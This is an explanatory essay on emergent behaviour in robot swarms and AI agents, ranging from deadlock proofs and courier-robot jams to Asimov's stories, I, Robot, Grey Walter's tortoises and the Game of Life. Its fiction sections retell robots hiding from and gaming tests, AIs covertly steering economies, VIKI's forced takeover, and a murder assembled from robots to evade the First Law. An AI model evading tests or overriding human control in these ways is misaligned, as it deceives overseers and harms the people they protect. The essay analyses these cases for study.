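# Emergent group behaviour in robots and AI agents: from Asimov's fiction to real systems

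## How a group of machines can do what none of them was told to do

Emergent group behaviour is a pattern in the activity of several machines that arises from the way they affect one another and is not written into any machine's program. It occurs in swarms of small robots, computer networks, electronic markets and, in the past few years, groups of AI agents built on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, including commands for other software). It can be useful, as when a swarm spreads through a building and searches it without a leader, but it can also be a nuisance or a danger. The subject grew out of zoologists' work on ants, termites and wasps and computer scientists' work on programs that run at the same time, and its vocabulary is still unsettled.

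### Two robots at a doorway

Two delivery robots can block a doorway even though neither is programmed to. Suppose both run the same program, which includes the rule "if another machine is at the doorway, wait". The rule works when an engineer tests a single robot. The robot gets through an empty doorway in each of a thousand trials, and when a cleaning machine is in the way, it waits for the machine to leave and then drives on. But if two of these robots reach the doorway from opposite sides at the same moment, each senses the other and waits. Because neither leaves, both keep waiting until a person intervenes.

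Even a test with two robots could easily miss this standstill, because it happens only when both reach the doorway at nearly the same time. If one arrives a few seconds ahead, it finds the doorway free and goes through, and the other waits a moment and follows. A pair may therefore run for weeks without trouble.

An obvious fix, "back off two seconds and retry", doesn't work if the robots are identical. Both back off at the same instant, wait two seconds, and return to find each other there again.

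The robots can get past each other if each draws its waiting time at random, one second or two, with equal chances. The four possible pairs of draws, (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), are equally likely. After an unequal pair, one robot returns a second before the other, finds the doorway free and goes through, assuming that a second is long enough. After an equal pair, they meet again. The probability of a tie is therefore 1/2 per round, the probability of *n* ties in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that the robots are still stuck after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. A fleet with 10,000 such meetings a day should expect about ten of them to last beyond the tenth round. This arithmetic assumes that the draws are independent. If both robots compute their random numbers with the same formula from the same starting value, as identical software easily might, they will always draw equal waits and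 stay stuck.

Delivery robots have run into this problem. In Balashikha, a city just east of Moscow, two courier robots met on a narrow pavement and stopped bumper to bumper. The regional outlet Подмосковье сегодня, in *«Первая авария будущего»* ("The first accident of the future"), reported that both programs had tried to give way at once, with too little room for either robot to manoeuvre. No public engineering log confirms the newspaper's explanation, but it closely matches the retry rule. The press office of the technology company Yandex told the outlet that the company's planning software had been trained on more than 4,000 years of simulated trips. Human operators also monitor the robots and can take over the controls. Two courier robots in Moscow got out of a similar standoff without an operator's help. According to NEWS.ru's *Опубликовано видео упершихся друг в друга роботов-курьеров*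 ("Video published of courier robots stuck against each other"), they blocked each other for two minutes until one reversed and pulled in close to a wall. Real robots are never perfectly identical, and small differences in position or timing can break the tie as a random draw would, though less reliably.

### Why a fixed rule cannot settle it

No clever wording of the retry rule would have helped. Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved this in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* for the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. Suppose that they all run the same program, start in the same state, have no central process or memory to consult, and make no random choices. Then no program can rule out *deadlock*, a state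 in which somebody is hungry and nobody ever eats again.

In the proof, the philosophers act in turn round the table, one small step each. If they all start a round in the same state, they all end it in the same state, because they run the same program. So if one of them ever ate, all would be eating at once, which is impossible because neighbours share a chopstick.

Lehmann and Rabin's solution removes the obstacle by using chance. Each philosopher draws "left" or "right" at random, waits for that chopstick, picks it up, and puts it down again if the other one is unavailable. Deadlock then has probability zero, even if an adversary who knows every past draw decides whose turn comes next. *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* shows that when two processes compete for a single resource, as in the doorway case, there is likewise no symmetric solution without chance,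 but there are several with it.

The guarantee applies to the group but not to each individual. Lehmann and Rabin also proved that one philosopher may starve while the others go on eating. They remarked that their proof came after several incorrect ones, even though the program has only sixteen short lines.

Random choice is one of several ways to break the tie. A rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first would also work, but the robots would no longer be interchangeable. *LIVEPOINT (2025)*, a control method for robots in cluttered spaces, has robots change their speed slightly when they detect a coming deadlock, without a central controller.

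Machines can also come to a standstill because they differ. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, describe a seat reservation system with two kinds of process. One kind reserves access to the payment record and then to the seat, and the other reserves them in the opposite order. Any number of processes of one kind can run together without trouble. When both kinds run together, sooner or later one process holds the payment record and waits for the seat while another holds the seat and waits for the payment record. As at the doorway, the standstill occurs because at least two members are waiting for one another. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock (2022)* proves that when two robots steer to avoid collision, either both are in deadlock or neither is.

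More capable agents do not escape the problem. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, seated five copies of the same language model at Dijkstra's table, gave each copy the rules in plain English and made all five act at once. Deadlock rates for five models from different developers ranged from 25% of runs (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). A program that picked legal moves at random deadlocked in 13% of runs, which makes sense if copies of one model tend to reach for the same fork at the same moment. When Gemini's copies were told to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing a fork, deadlock fell from 27 runs in 30 to none in 20. The samples are small, but the drop is still far too large to be luck. The deadlock count is generous, because it includes any moment when every fork is taken and nobody can eat, even if somebody might have put a fork down a turn later.

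### The terms

An *agent* is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A *local rule* is an instruction that uses only what one agent can sense or remember, such as "if another machine is at the doorway, wait." The rule "if the other robot's delivery is more urgent, wait" is local only if the robots can find out which delivery is more urgent.

An *interaction* occurs when one agent's action changes what another does. In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau trace the concept's use in the study of insects to the French biologist Etienne Rabaud, although he argued throughout his career that each insect in a colony works as if it were alone.

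*Group behaviour* is a pattern that can be described only for several agents together, such as a cluster or a traffic jam. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) define such patterns exactly by computing a few numbers from the agents' visible movements. The group shows the behaviour whenever those numbers fall within a stated range. For example, milling, in which agents drive round in a ring, requires an average speed above zero and a "circliness" of zero. Circliness is the difference between the largest and smallest distances of any agent from the centre, divided by the smallest. For the doorway, an observer could check, without seeing the robots' code, whether two robots are within a metre of the door and none has passed through for a minute.

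*Emergent behaviour* is group behaviour that arises from interactions and is not written into any agent's program. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems (2022)* uses nearly the same definition but adds that an observer must find the pattern interesting. Vega and Nowzari report that researchers have no agreed definition, and some philosophers and scientists require emergent behaviour to be surprising or unpredictable. The definition here does not, so the standstill at the doorway is still emergent after one understands it.

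Adding a second door and some snow to the building example illustrates the remaining terms. Each robot now follows the rule "take the door with the firmer track". The first robot picks a door at random and packs down the snow in front of it. The next robot finds a slightly firmer track there, takes the same door and packs the snow harder. Twenty robots later, all the traffic goes through that door.

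This is *feedback*, a loop in which the result of an action makes the same action more likely (positive feedback, as with the snow) or less likely (negative feedback). Negative feedback occurs if the robots also avoid queues, because a growing line at the busy door sends some of them to the empty one. Kopetz and colleagues describe positive feedback in an industrial plant. A serious fault sets off a burst of alarm messages, which slows the network. Senders whose messages go unacknowledged for too long resend them, which slows the network further, and it may eventually collapse.

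The robots in the snow influence one another through the changes they make to their shared environment, without exchanging messages. This indirect influence is called *stigmergy*. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest with no one directing them. In Theraulaz and Bonabeau's account, the nest's current shape triggers a worker to build, which changes the shape, and the new shape triggers the next action, by the same termite or another.

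A 1978 experiment showed how a half-finished structure can determine what its builder does next. A solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor* digs a hole for its nest and then builds a mud funnel over the entrance in five fixed stages. The experimenter made a round hole in the neck of a half-finished funnel. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the new hole. A round hole was its cue to start a funnel, and it had no other record of how far the work had got. This experiment involved only one animal, so it did not show group behaviour, but the same mechanism coordinates a group when several builders respond to one another's work. Ant trails are the standard example. Heylighen's *Stigmergy* describes how an ant returning with food reinforces its trail, stronger trails attract more ants, and the colony settles on an efficient route although no ant has compared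 any two routes.

Stigmergy is awkward for engineers because it rarely appears on a diagram of the system. A diagram of the communication links between delivery robots, for example, may leave out the snow through which they influence one another. Kopetz and colleagues call an indirect influence that neither the sender nor the designer knows about a *hidden channel*, and they count such channels among the sources of unexpected behaviour.

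### Wanted, unplanned and ordered from above

Designers often want emergence. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots and small wheeled research robots carry out foraging, formation driving and search-and-rescue missions. Each robot estimates how crowded its surroundings are, and one component of its motion takes it towards the emptier side, faster where the crowding changes more steeply. The designers chose this rule because it spreads the group out. *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017) lists flocking, foraging, collective transport and collective construction among the behaviours that robot swarms had already shown in the laboratory.

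*Unplanned behaviour* is emergent behaviour that the designers neither intended nor foresaw. The standstill at the doorway is an example, as is most of what Mogul had in mind in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* when he warned that larger and more connected software would produce more of it. Whether a behaviour is unplanned depends on what its designers knew at the time. When programmers first ran several processes on one computer, some systems occasionally stopped permanently although every process worked flawlessly alone, and nobody could explain why. According to Kopetz and colleagues, computer scientists had a full explanation by about 1970. Students now learn the standard ways to prevent the problem, so an engineer who ships the waiting rule today has made an ordinary mistake. In the slides of *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby asks whether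 such failures are emergent or "just unexpected" and leans towards the latter, though a failure can be both under the definitions used here.

Both kinds differ from behaviour under *central control*, in which one process collects information about all the agents and sends each one instructions. If a controller at the doorway lets one robot through and holds the other, the traffic flows, but the order of passage is not emergent because the controller's program sets it. Vega and Nowzari compare a drone light show, in which some 400 drones form the image of a bird, with a flock of starlings. Engineers tend to call both swarms. Biologists object because they care about the process behind the pattern, and in a typical light show somebody has planned every drone's path in advance.

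Working systems mix central control with emergent behaviour. In the Lincoln Park area of Chicago, a runner found at least a dozen delivery robots jammed together on a pavement. Those in the middle were apparently trying to get out while those at the ends stood still. The operator, Coco Robotics, told CBS News that several robots leaving their station had received new routes at the same time (*Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*). If a dispatch system sent those routes, a central instruction brought the robots together. But presumably nobody instructed them to jam together, and a robot travelling alone would have had no other robots in its way.

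The doorway example involved two robots, one rule and a few lines of arithmetic, and a careful engineer could have caught the problem on paper. With hundreds of robots, or with agents whose rules nobody wrote down, two questions become much harder to answer: where such behaviour comes from, and how far anyone can foresee it. A scientist in the film *I, Robot* asks roughly the first question about stored robots that crowd together.

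## Robot groups in Asimov's stories and in the film I, Robot

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, the roboticist Dr Alfred Lanning asks in a voiceover why some robots left in darkness seek out the light, and why robots stored in an empty space "group together, rather than stand alone" (quoted on IMDb's *I, Robot* page). Isaac Asimov, the American writer whose 1950 story collection gave the film its title, did not write these lines. Lanning's partial answer is that there have always been "ghosts in the machine", random segments of code that combine to form unexpected protocols. He then wonders whether there is more to it, perhaps even a soul.

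### Where the speech came from

The film began as a script unrelated to Asimov. In Screenwriter's Utopia's *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT* (2004), the screenwriter Jeff Vintar recalled selling "Hardwired" to Disney in 1995. It was a murder mystery set on a single floor of a high-tech building, with a human detective and suspects who were robots, computers, cyborgs and holograms. 20th Century Fox later took over the script and, when Vintar was already rewriting it, acquired the rights to Asimov's collection. Vintar renamed his heroine Susan Calvin, after Asimov's robot psychologist, renamed the company U.S. Robotics and added Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He also credited one scene, in which a robot hides among identical robots, to an Asimov story.

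The speech seems to have been added late in the script's development. The August 2002 draft of *I, Robot* (Vintar, 2002) includes Lanning, but as a harried head of research who never gives the speech. The dead inventor is a Doctor Hogenmiller. Another screenwriter, Akiva Goldsman, later reworked the script; a Fox executive had asked him to help improve it, according to SYFY WIRE's *I, Robot Screenwriters Reveal Unmade Sequel Ideas*. Vintar or Goldsman therefore probably added the speech after August 2002, though it could have appeared in an earlier version and been restored.

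Vintar's script had machines gathering before it had the speech. On a screen in Hogenmiller's laboratory, simulated creatures huddle in groups and follow one another about. Later, a frightened night foreman takes the detective, Del Spooner, to a dark field "where the robots meet", and robots lurch out of the dark one after another. One has a broken arm. Another walks into Spooner's car and welcomes it home. The field is a junkyard, so the robots are presumably there because people dumped them. In the last scene, however, dozens of them form a perfect circle around the fugitive robot, Sonny, and Vintar doesn't explain why.

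None of the nine stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* is about stored robots that crowd together. He wrote 37 robot short stories in all, and several novels, so there may be a passing remark about it in one of the others. In "Let's Get Together" (1957), robots do converge on one place, but a hostile power has arranged it. Each robot carries part of a bomb that goes off when they meet.

### A robot running in circles

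Asimov first spelled out the Three Laws in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The trouble in "Runaround" involves only one robot, but the story sets the pattern for Asimov's stories about groups. On Mercury, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool because their life support will soon fail without it. Speedy doesn't come back, and they find him running in a huge circle around the pool, quoting Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk.

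Something near the pool could destroy Speedy. He was expensive, so his makers strengthened his Third Law, and Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak hold. Speedy approaches the pool until the danger outweighs the order, then backs away. Asimov gives no numbers, but invented ones show how the balance works. If the order pulls with a strength of 4 at every distance, and the danger pushes with a strength of 100 divided by the distance in metres, the two are equal at 25 metres. The push is stronger than the pull inside that distance and weaker outside it, so Speedy always drifts back to a circle 25 metres from the danger. This negative feedback explains why the engineers' first remedy fails. They put oxalic acid, which can also destroy him, in his path, hoping that more danger will drive him home, but he finds a new balance farther out. With the invented numbers, doubling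 the danger moves the circle out to 50 metres.

Powell finally walks out into heat that will kill him. The First Law outranks both of the others, and Speedy comes to the rescue.

### Six subsidiaries and one too many

In "Catch That Rabbit" (1944), the same engineers test a mining robot on an asteroid. The robot, DV-5 or "Dave", directs six subsidiary robots, his "fingers", through a kind of field that roboticists do not fully understand. The team digs ore when people are present, but when left alone it sometimes stops, and Dave marches the six about in strange formations, like a drill squad or a troupe of dancers. Afterwards he has no memory of it and is as puzzled as the engineers.

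They question one of the subsidiaries. It recalls that the marching always began at a difficult moment, such as just after a small cave-in. Each time, Dave started to send an order but replaced it with the order to march before the subsidiary could take it in.

Powell works out that the problem is the number of subsidiaries. They largely run themselves in routine work, but in an emergency Dave has to direct all six at once. His brain can't manage that, so he marches them up and down instead, much as a flustered person twiddles his fingers. A human nearby takes some of the initiative off him, so the fault never appears while anybody is watching. By this time Powell and Donovan are trapped under a rockfall they caused while trying to provoke the fault. They shoot one of the subsidiaries. Dave can cope with the remaining five, so the marching stops and he digs the two men out, as the First Law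 requires.

Dave orders every step of the marching, so it is not emergent in the sense used here. But it is unplanned, and it depends on the size of the group. It would not have appeared in a test with five subsidiaries, however long the test ran, or in a test with six if an engineer had stood beside them.

### Robots that talk to one another

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) comes closer to showing emergent behaviour. At a research base in space, physicists work for short periods near radiation that does them little harm but ruins robots' brains. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to save them and being destroyed. The base therefore orders some robots with a modified First Law, which forbids harming people but not letting them come to harm. An irritated physicist tells one of these, Nestor 10, to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary robots that look exactly like it.

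Susan Calvin has to find Nestor 10 among 63 robots. She seats a man in a chair, lets a heavy weight fall towards him and has it knocked aside at the last moment. The ordinary robots must run to save him, but Nestor 10 doesn't have to. All 63 run, because Nestor 10 has seen through the test and imitates the others. She repeats the test with electric cables between the robots and the man, after telling the robots that the current would kill them. The 62 ordinary robots should still run while Nestor 10 stays put, but none of the 63 moves.

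The ordinary robots' First Law is intact, but Nestor 10 has given them an argument that is hard to fault. A robot that dies on the way cannot save the man, so it had better survive and save somebody else later. Calvin's test assumes that the 63 robots will decide independently. Because they can talk, one argument leads them all to the same decision, and the 62 ordinary robots sit and watch a man in apparent danger. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and it comes from an interaction, so it meets the definition of emergent behaviour, although it is an odd example because one member of the group wanted it to happen.

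Calvin succeeds when she tests what the robots know. She tells them that deadly gamma rays will lie between them and the chair, but uses harmless infrared. Nestor 10 has learned from the physicists to tell the two apart. It forgets that the others cannot, and is the only one to get up.

Vintar kept the two failed tests in his 2002 draft, with 50 ordinary robots and one fugitive. After the second test, in which no robot moves, Calvin demands to know where they got the idea, and all 51 reply in unison, "One of us." Spooner then orders them to stand still and has a trailer dropped on them. The 50 ordinary robots stay still, and the fugitive jumps clear. Vintar told Screenwriter's Utopia that the finished screenplay had about 1,000 robots in this scene because casting Will Smith justified the expense.

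Of these stories, "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) comes closest to Lanning's picture of robots in storage. U.S. Robots wants to sell robots on Earth, where they will meet children, fools and criminals as well as engineers, and the Second Law requires them to obey everybody. So the company builds robots that can judge whose orders deserve more weight. One of them, George Ten, asks to discuss the problem with his predecessor, George Nine. The two recommend getting the public used to robots by starting with robot birds and insects so limited that they need no Laws. The company is pleased with the advice and puts both Georges into storage.

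George Nine and George Ten have a little power left, enough to exchange a few words at long intervals. They return to their instructions, which are to prefer the orders of people with better minds, characters and knowledge, and to ignore superficial differences of body. George Ten asks which individual George Nine has met ranks highest by that standard. George Nine names George Ten, and George Ten names George Nine. Since they consider a metal body only a superficial difference, they conclude that they are human beings and that their orders should count most.

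Each step follows from instructions the engineers had approved. The conversation also matters, because neither robot has to put itself first when the other does that for it. Nobody was listening, because the engineers thought they had turned the robots off.

### A revolt by command

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four large computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions. Small problems have appeared: a canal is behind schedule, there is too much steel, and a few managers have lost their jobs. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their advice. Calvin agrees but tells him that it makes no difference, because a Machine allows for disobedience in its next answer. The errors are deliberate, and just large enough to remove hostile managers from positions where they could do damage. The Machines have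 extended the First Law from individual human beings to humanity. If humanity needs the Machines, they must protect themselves while harming people as little as possible.

Asimov gives no sign that the Machines have to communicate to reach this conclusion. Each could reach it alone from the same Law, just as four copies of a calculator would give the same answer, so communication isn't needed to explain their agreement.

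The film turns this idea into an uprising. VIKI, the central computer of U.S. Robotics, also concludes that protecting humanity allows it to override individual people, but it uses force. The company's new NS-5 robots are permanently networked to VIKI. On its orders, they impose a curfew, attack people who resist and smash older robots. Spooner, Calvin and Sonny destroy VIKI, and the NS-5s stop at once.

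The thousands of robots in these scenes act together because one program sends them commands, so their revolt isn't emergent. The older robots, by contrast, have no link to that program, and they try to protect Spooner. If the revolt had arisen from interactions among the robots, destroying one computer would probably not have ended it so completely.

In the 2002 draft, the computer, Hector, has to get round the First Law, so it uses a subtler method. It assembles a killer out of spare robots in Hogenmiller's laboratory. One robot holds the scientist's head, another opens his mouth, others put a gun in his hand and bend his arm, and a mild electric shock makes his thumb pull the trigger. The assembled machine then takes itself apart. Spooner reasons that no single robot killed Hogenmiller, so none of them broke the First Law.

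He is too lenient with the robots. The First Law also forbids standing by while a human is harmed, so any robot that understood what the others were doing would have had to stop them. The plan works only if no robot knows enough to understand this. Asimov had used the same idea in the novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), where a detective argues that one robot can poison a drink and another can serve it without either knowing that it is doing harm. The detective concludes that the First Law covers only the harm a robot knows about. Harmlessness in this sense is not a *compositional property*, meaning a property that a group is sure to have if each of its members has it. Hector planned the murder, so it is no more emergent than VIKI's revolt. But similar harm could occur without a planner if two robots happened to receive errands that were dangerous only in combination.

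### Loose code or untested rules

Asimov's engineers nearly always trace odd behaviour to rules applied in a situation nobody had tested. Each explanation can be checked by making a specific change. If Dave has too many subsidiaries, removing one should stop the marching. If Speedy is caught between the Second and Third Laws, a First Law emergency should free him. "Liar!" (1941) is a partial exception, because nobody identifies the manufacturing accident that lets a robot read minds, but how the robot uses this ability still follows from the First Law.

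Asimov wrote both the faults and the diagnoses, so his engineers' success rate is not evidence about real machines. In these five stories, Powell, Donovan and Calvin explain a robot's behaviour only after it has happened. Nobody predicts the trouble by reading the Laws, even though the Laws are short.

Lanning's "random segments of code" would be much harder to check. Programs do contain forgotten parts that can interact in ways their programmers missed, but code does not drift around inside a robot and join other code. Lanning also looks for the cause inside each robot, while the standstill at the doorway required no fault in either robot, since both ran a correct copy of a sensible rule. Elsewhere in the film, Lanning reasons much more like an Asimov engineer. In an exchange with Spooner quoted on IMDb, his hologram calls the Three Laws perfect and says that they lead to only one logical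 outcome, revolution.

Lanning's two questions also differ in kind, because one robot alone can seek light but it takes several to form a group. Seeking light could itself produce a group. If every robot in a dark store heads for the same crack under the door, they all end up clustered there without interacting, so the cluster is not emergent. Lanning could have tested this by covering the crack. If the robots still crowded together, he would have had to look at what they do when they meet. Real robots have shown both habits. Some head for light because a sensor steers their motors, and others cluster because of how they move when they run into something.

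## Early machines and models that surprised their makers, 1948–1987

A very simple robot can head for light. In 1948 and 1949, William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol who studied the brain's electrical activity, built two that did, working at home with his wife, Vivian. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. Walter could not build a model with as many parts as the brain has cells, but he suspected that the number of cells mattered less than the richness of the connections between them, so he gave each tortoise the equivalent of two cells. In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Owen Holland used Walter's notes, circuit diagrams and photographs to work out what the machines had really done.

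### Two valves and a shell

Each tortoise ran on three wheels. The front wheel both drove and steered, and a steering motor kept turning it in one direction. A photoelectric cell sat on the steering shaft, so it always faced the way the wheel pointed, and a shield let in light only from the front. The shell hung on a rubber mount and closed a switch when something knocked it or a slope tipped it.

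The two "nerve cells" were valves, the glass tubes used to amplify signals before transistors. The first valve amplified the signal from the photocell and passed it to the second, which amplified it again. Each valve controlled a relay, a switch that changes over when enough current flows through it. In moderate light, the signal was too weak to switch the first relay, but after the second valve it was strong enough to switch the second. A bright light switched both. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes what the motors did in each case.

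| Situation | Steering motor | Driving motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | full speed | half speed | loops across the floor |
| Moderate light | off | full speed | heads for the light |
| Bright light | half speed | full speed | veers away |
| Contact or steep slope | alternates between full and half | alternates between half and full | pushes and turns until free |

When a tortoise's shell touched an obstacle, a switch connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. This positive feedback made the circuit oscillate about once a second. The circuit couldn't amplify the light signal while it oscillated, so a stuck tortoise didn't respond to lamps.

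The tortoise approached a lamp clumsily. When light stopped the steering motor, the wheel usually stood at an angle to the body, so the tortoise drove in a curve and soon lost the light. The wheel then had to make most of a full turn before the photocell faced the lamp again. But each correction left the tortoise better aimed, and eventually it drove more or less straight.

Walter's notes from about 1960 describe the tortoise moving around a room with small, light obstacles on the floor. As it drove towards a lamp, veered off and wandered about, it knocked the obstacles aside and sometimes left them neatly against the wall. It looked like tidying, although the circuit had no part for that. Later experimenters built robots that gather objects into heaps, also without a mechanism specifically for doing so.

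### The lamp on the nose

Walter fitted each tortoise with a small lamp to show when the steering motor was running. The lamp was on in the dark. When the photocell picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the lamp went out.

The lamp also affected the tortoise's behaviour. When the tortoise faced a mirror, the lamp's reflection reached the photocell, which stopped the steering and turned the lamp off. Without the reflection, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. The tortoise kept repeating this cycle, in Walter's words "flickering, twittering and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". In a 1954 talk quoted in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, he admitted that this behaviour and the one he described next had been "quite frankly, surprising to us", though "we ought to have been able to predict them".

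Two tortoises could affect each other in much the same way. If they meet face to face in the dark and each photocell picks up the other's lamp, both lamps go out. Both machines then lose the light and start scanning again, and their lamps come back on. Walter reported a mutual oscillation that ended in "a stately retreat". If one tortoise detects the other's lamp slightly earlier, only its own lamp goes out, and the other has nothing to drive towards until the first loses its aim.

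This behaviour is emergent in the sense used here because it requires two machines, and neither has a circuit for meeting another tortoise or any way to tell a tortoise from a bulb. Testing one tortoise in a room without mirrors would have shown only that the lamp worked. Walter had also unintentionally created what Kopetz and colleagues call a hidden channel, because a lamp he had installed for his own benefit let each machine steer the other.

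### What Holland could confirm

Walter argued that the mirror dance occurred only when a tortoise faced its own reflection, so a biologist who saw an animal do it could fairly credit the animal with recognising itself. The circuit gives little support for this, because any lamp would have had the same effect if someone had wired it to go out whenever the steering stopped.

It is also uncertain how well the tortoises danced. The best evidence is a set of long-exposure photographs. Walter put a lighted candle on each tortoise's back to trace its path in the dark, but the candle was brighter than the tortoise's own lamp and, unlike the lamp, stayed lit. In one picture Elsie chases the reflection of its own candle in a polished fire-screen. Holland therefore concluded that candles had probably caused at least part of the famous encounter between Elmer and Elsie. The University of the West of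 England's captions to the same photographs still describe a dance that broke up when a light came on in the tortoises' hutch.

The mirror photograph has the same problem. It shows a regular zigzag, which Holland reads as Elsie approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the glass and backing off. The drawing Walter published in 1950 shows a far more irregular path. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* adds a second-hand report from 2009 that the Bristol team with working replicas could not reproduce the dance satisfactorily. The oscillation follows from the circuit, and Walter presumably saw something like it, but no surviving record shows it clearly.

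Holland found good evidence that the tortoises sought light, got round obstacles and entered the hutch, but none that they ever completed Walter's scheme for recharging themselves. In that scheme, the amplifiers would weaken as the battery ran down, so the lamp in the hutch would stop repelling the tortoise and attract it instead. Once the tortoise had recharged, the lamp would repel it again and it would leave. The principle is sound, but the lamp set the first hutch on fire, and nobody put a charger in the replacement.

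Walter also placed a tortoise midway between two equal lights. Its rotating photocell detected one light before the other, so the tortoise set off instead of staying put like the two robots at the doorway. Walter called this free will, "in the sense of unpredictability". A more modest description is that scanning breaks the tie, as a random draw would. The photograph shows Elsie visiting both candles, although Holland could not explain the last part of its route to the second.

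### Braitenberg's wires

A tortoise has to turn its one eye to locate a light. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments, that a robot with two eyes can do without valves, relays or scanning. One of his vehicles is a cart with a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each of its two wheels. Each sensor is wired to one motor, and more light on the sensor makes that motor's wheel turn faster.

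Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the cart and to the left, so that the left sensor receives more light and drives its wheel at 6 centimetres a second, while the right sensor drives the other wheel at 4. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the cart turns towards its slower wheel at (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 radians a second, or about 11 degrees a second. With uncrossed wires, the left sensor drives the left wheel, so the cart swings right, away from the lamp, and slows down as its sensors receive less light. With crossed wires, the left sensor drives the right wheel, so the cart swings left, towards the lamp. As it gets closer, both sensors receive more light, and the cart speeds up and runs into the lamp.

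If light slows the wheels instead, uncrossed wires make the left wheel the slower one, so the cart turns towards the lamp, loses speed and stops in front of it. Crossed wires turn it away, and it speeds up as it leaves. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the introduction to a computer simulation of these carts, notes that we might call such behaviour aggression or love if we did not know the wiring.

Lanning wanted to know why some robots left in darkness seek out the light. A robot would do so if each of its two light sensors were wired to slow the wheel on its own side. In the dark both wheels run at full speed, so the robot keeps going until it comes within range of a lamp, turns towards it and stops. Someone who found it there in the morning could easily think it had gone looking for the light. The robot needs only two sensors, two motors and two wires to do this, without a soul or stray code. Braitenberg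 expected readers to use psychological words anyway, and reminded them, in a passage quoted in University of Sussex course notes, that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves".

His later vehicles make the temptation stronger. In one, a motor responds only when the light passes a threshold, so the vehicle may sit still for a while and then suddenly set off. According to lecture notes from Sarah Lawrence College, it seems to ponder its decisions.

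Braitenberg drew from these examples a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", which holds that it is much easier to build a machine that behaves in an interesting way than to figure out how one works inside by watching it. One reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. From across a room, a cart with crossed wires that speed its wheels, a cart with uncrossed wires that slow them and a tortoise would all seem to behave alike until they neared the lamp, where the first cart crashes, the second stops and the tortoise veers off. Braitenberg also thought that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity, according to Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015).

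Walter had noticed the difficulty thirty years earlier. He counted seven possible states of a brain with two cells, A and B: neither is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. He wrote that an observer could recognise the first four by watching, but would have to interfere with the brain to identify the other three.

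Holland's study of the photographs supports both men. One photograph shows Elsie circling a lamp at a distance. Walter wrote in his commentary that the lamp was too bright and drove the tortoise off. Holland could not tell from the trace whether this was true or whether Elsie had kept losing the light through poor aim, even though he had the circuit diagram and was studying a single machine with two valves. Experiments make this kind of analysis easier. Somebody with a working tortoise could dim the lamp and see whether the circle shrank.

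### A moving object that the rules never mention

Knowing every rule does not always help much to predict a system's behaviour either. The Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life with rules that fit in three lines, and he chose them because he could not see where they would lead. He and his students tried out versions by hand with poker chips, foreign coins and cowrie shells, according to Stanford University's *The Game of Life*. The columnist Martin Gardner (1970) presented the result to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I*.

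The game runs on an endless chessboard. Each square, or cell, has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and either holds a counter or is empty. At each tick, three rules apply to all cells at once:

- A counter with two or three neighbouring counters stays.
- A counter with fewer than two or more than three disappears.
- An empty cell with exactly three neighbouring counters gains one.

The pattern called a *glider* has five counters. These are its first four ticks, with # for a counter and a dot for an empty cell:

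```
start      tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first tick, the top counter and the one at the left end of the third row disappear because each has only one neighbour. The other three stay. Two empty cells with exactly three neighbours fill up, one at the left of the second row and one in the bottom row. At the second tick, the counter at the left of the second row disappears because it has one neighbour, the first counter in the third row disappears because it has four, and two new ones appear. The shape is now a mirror image of the original. The third tick removes two isolated counters, the fourth removes one isolated and one crowded counter, and each adds two more.

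The original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right, but none of the five original counters has survived. Every four ticks the glider moves another cell in the same direction, and on an empty board it continues forever. The rules specify how to count neighbours and contain nothing about motion or direction. If each cell is an agent that follows a local rule, the glider is emergent behaviour of those cells.

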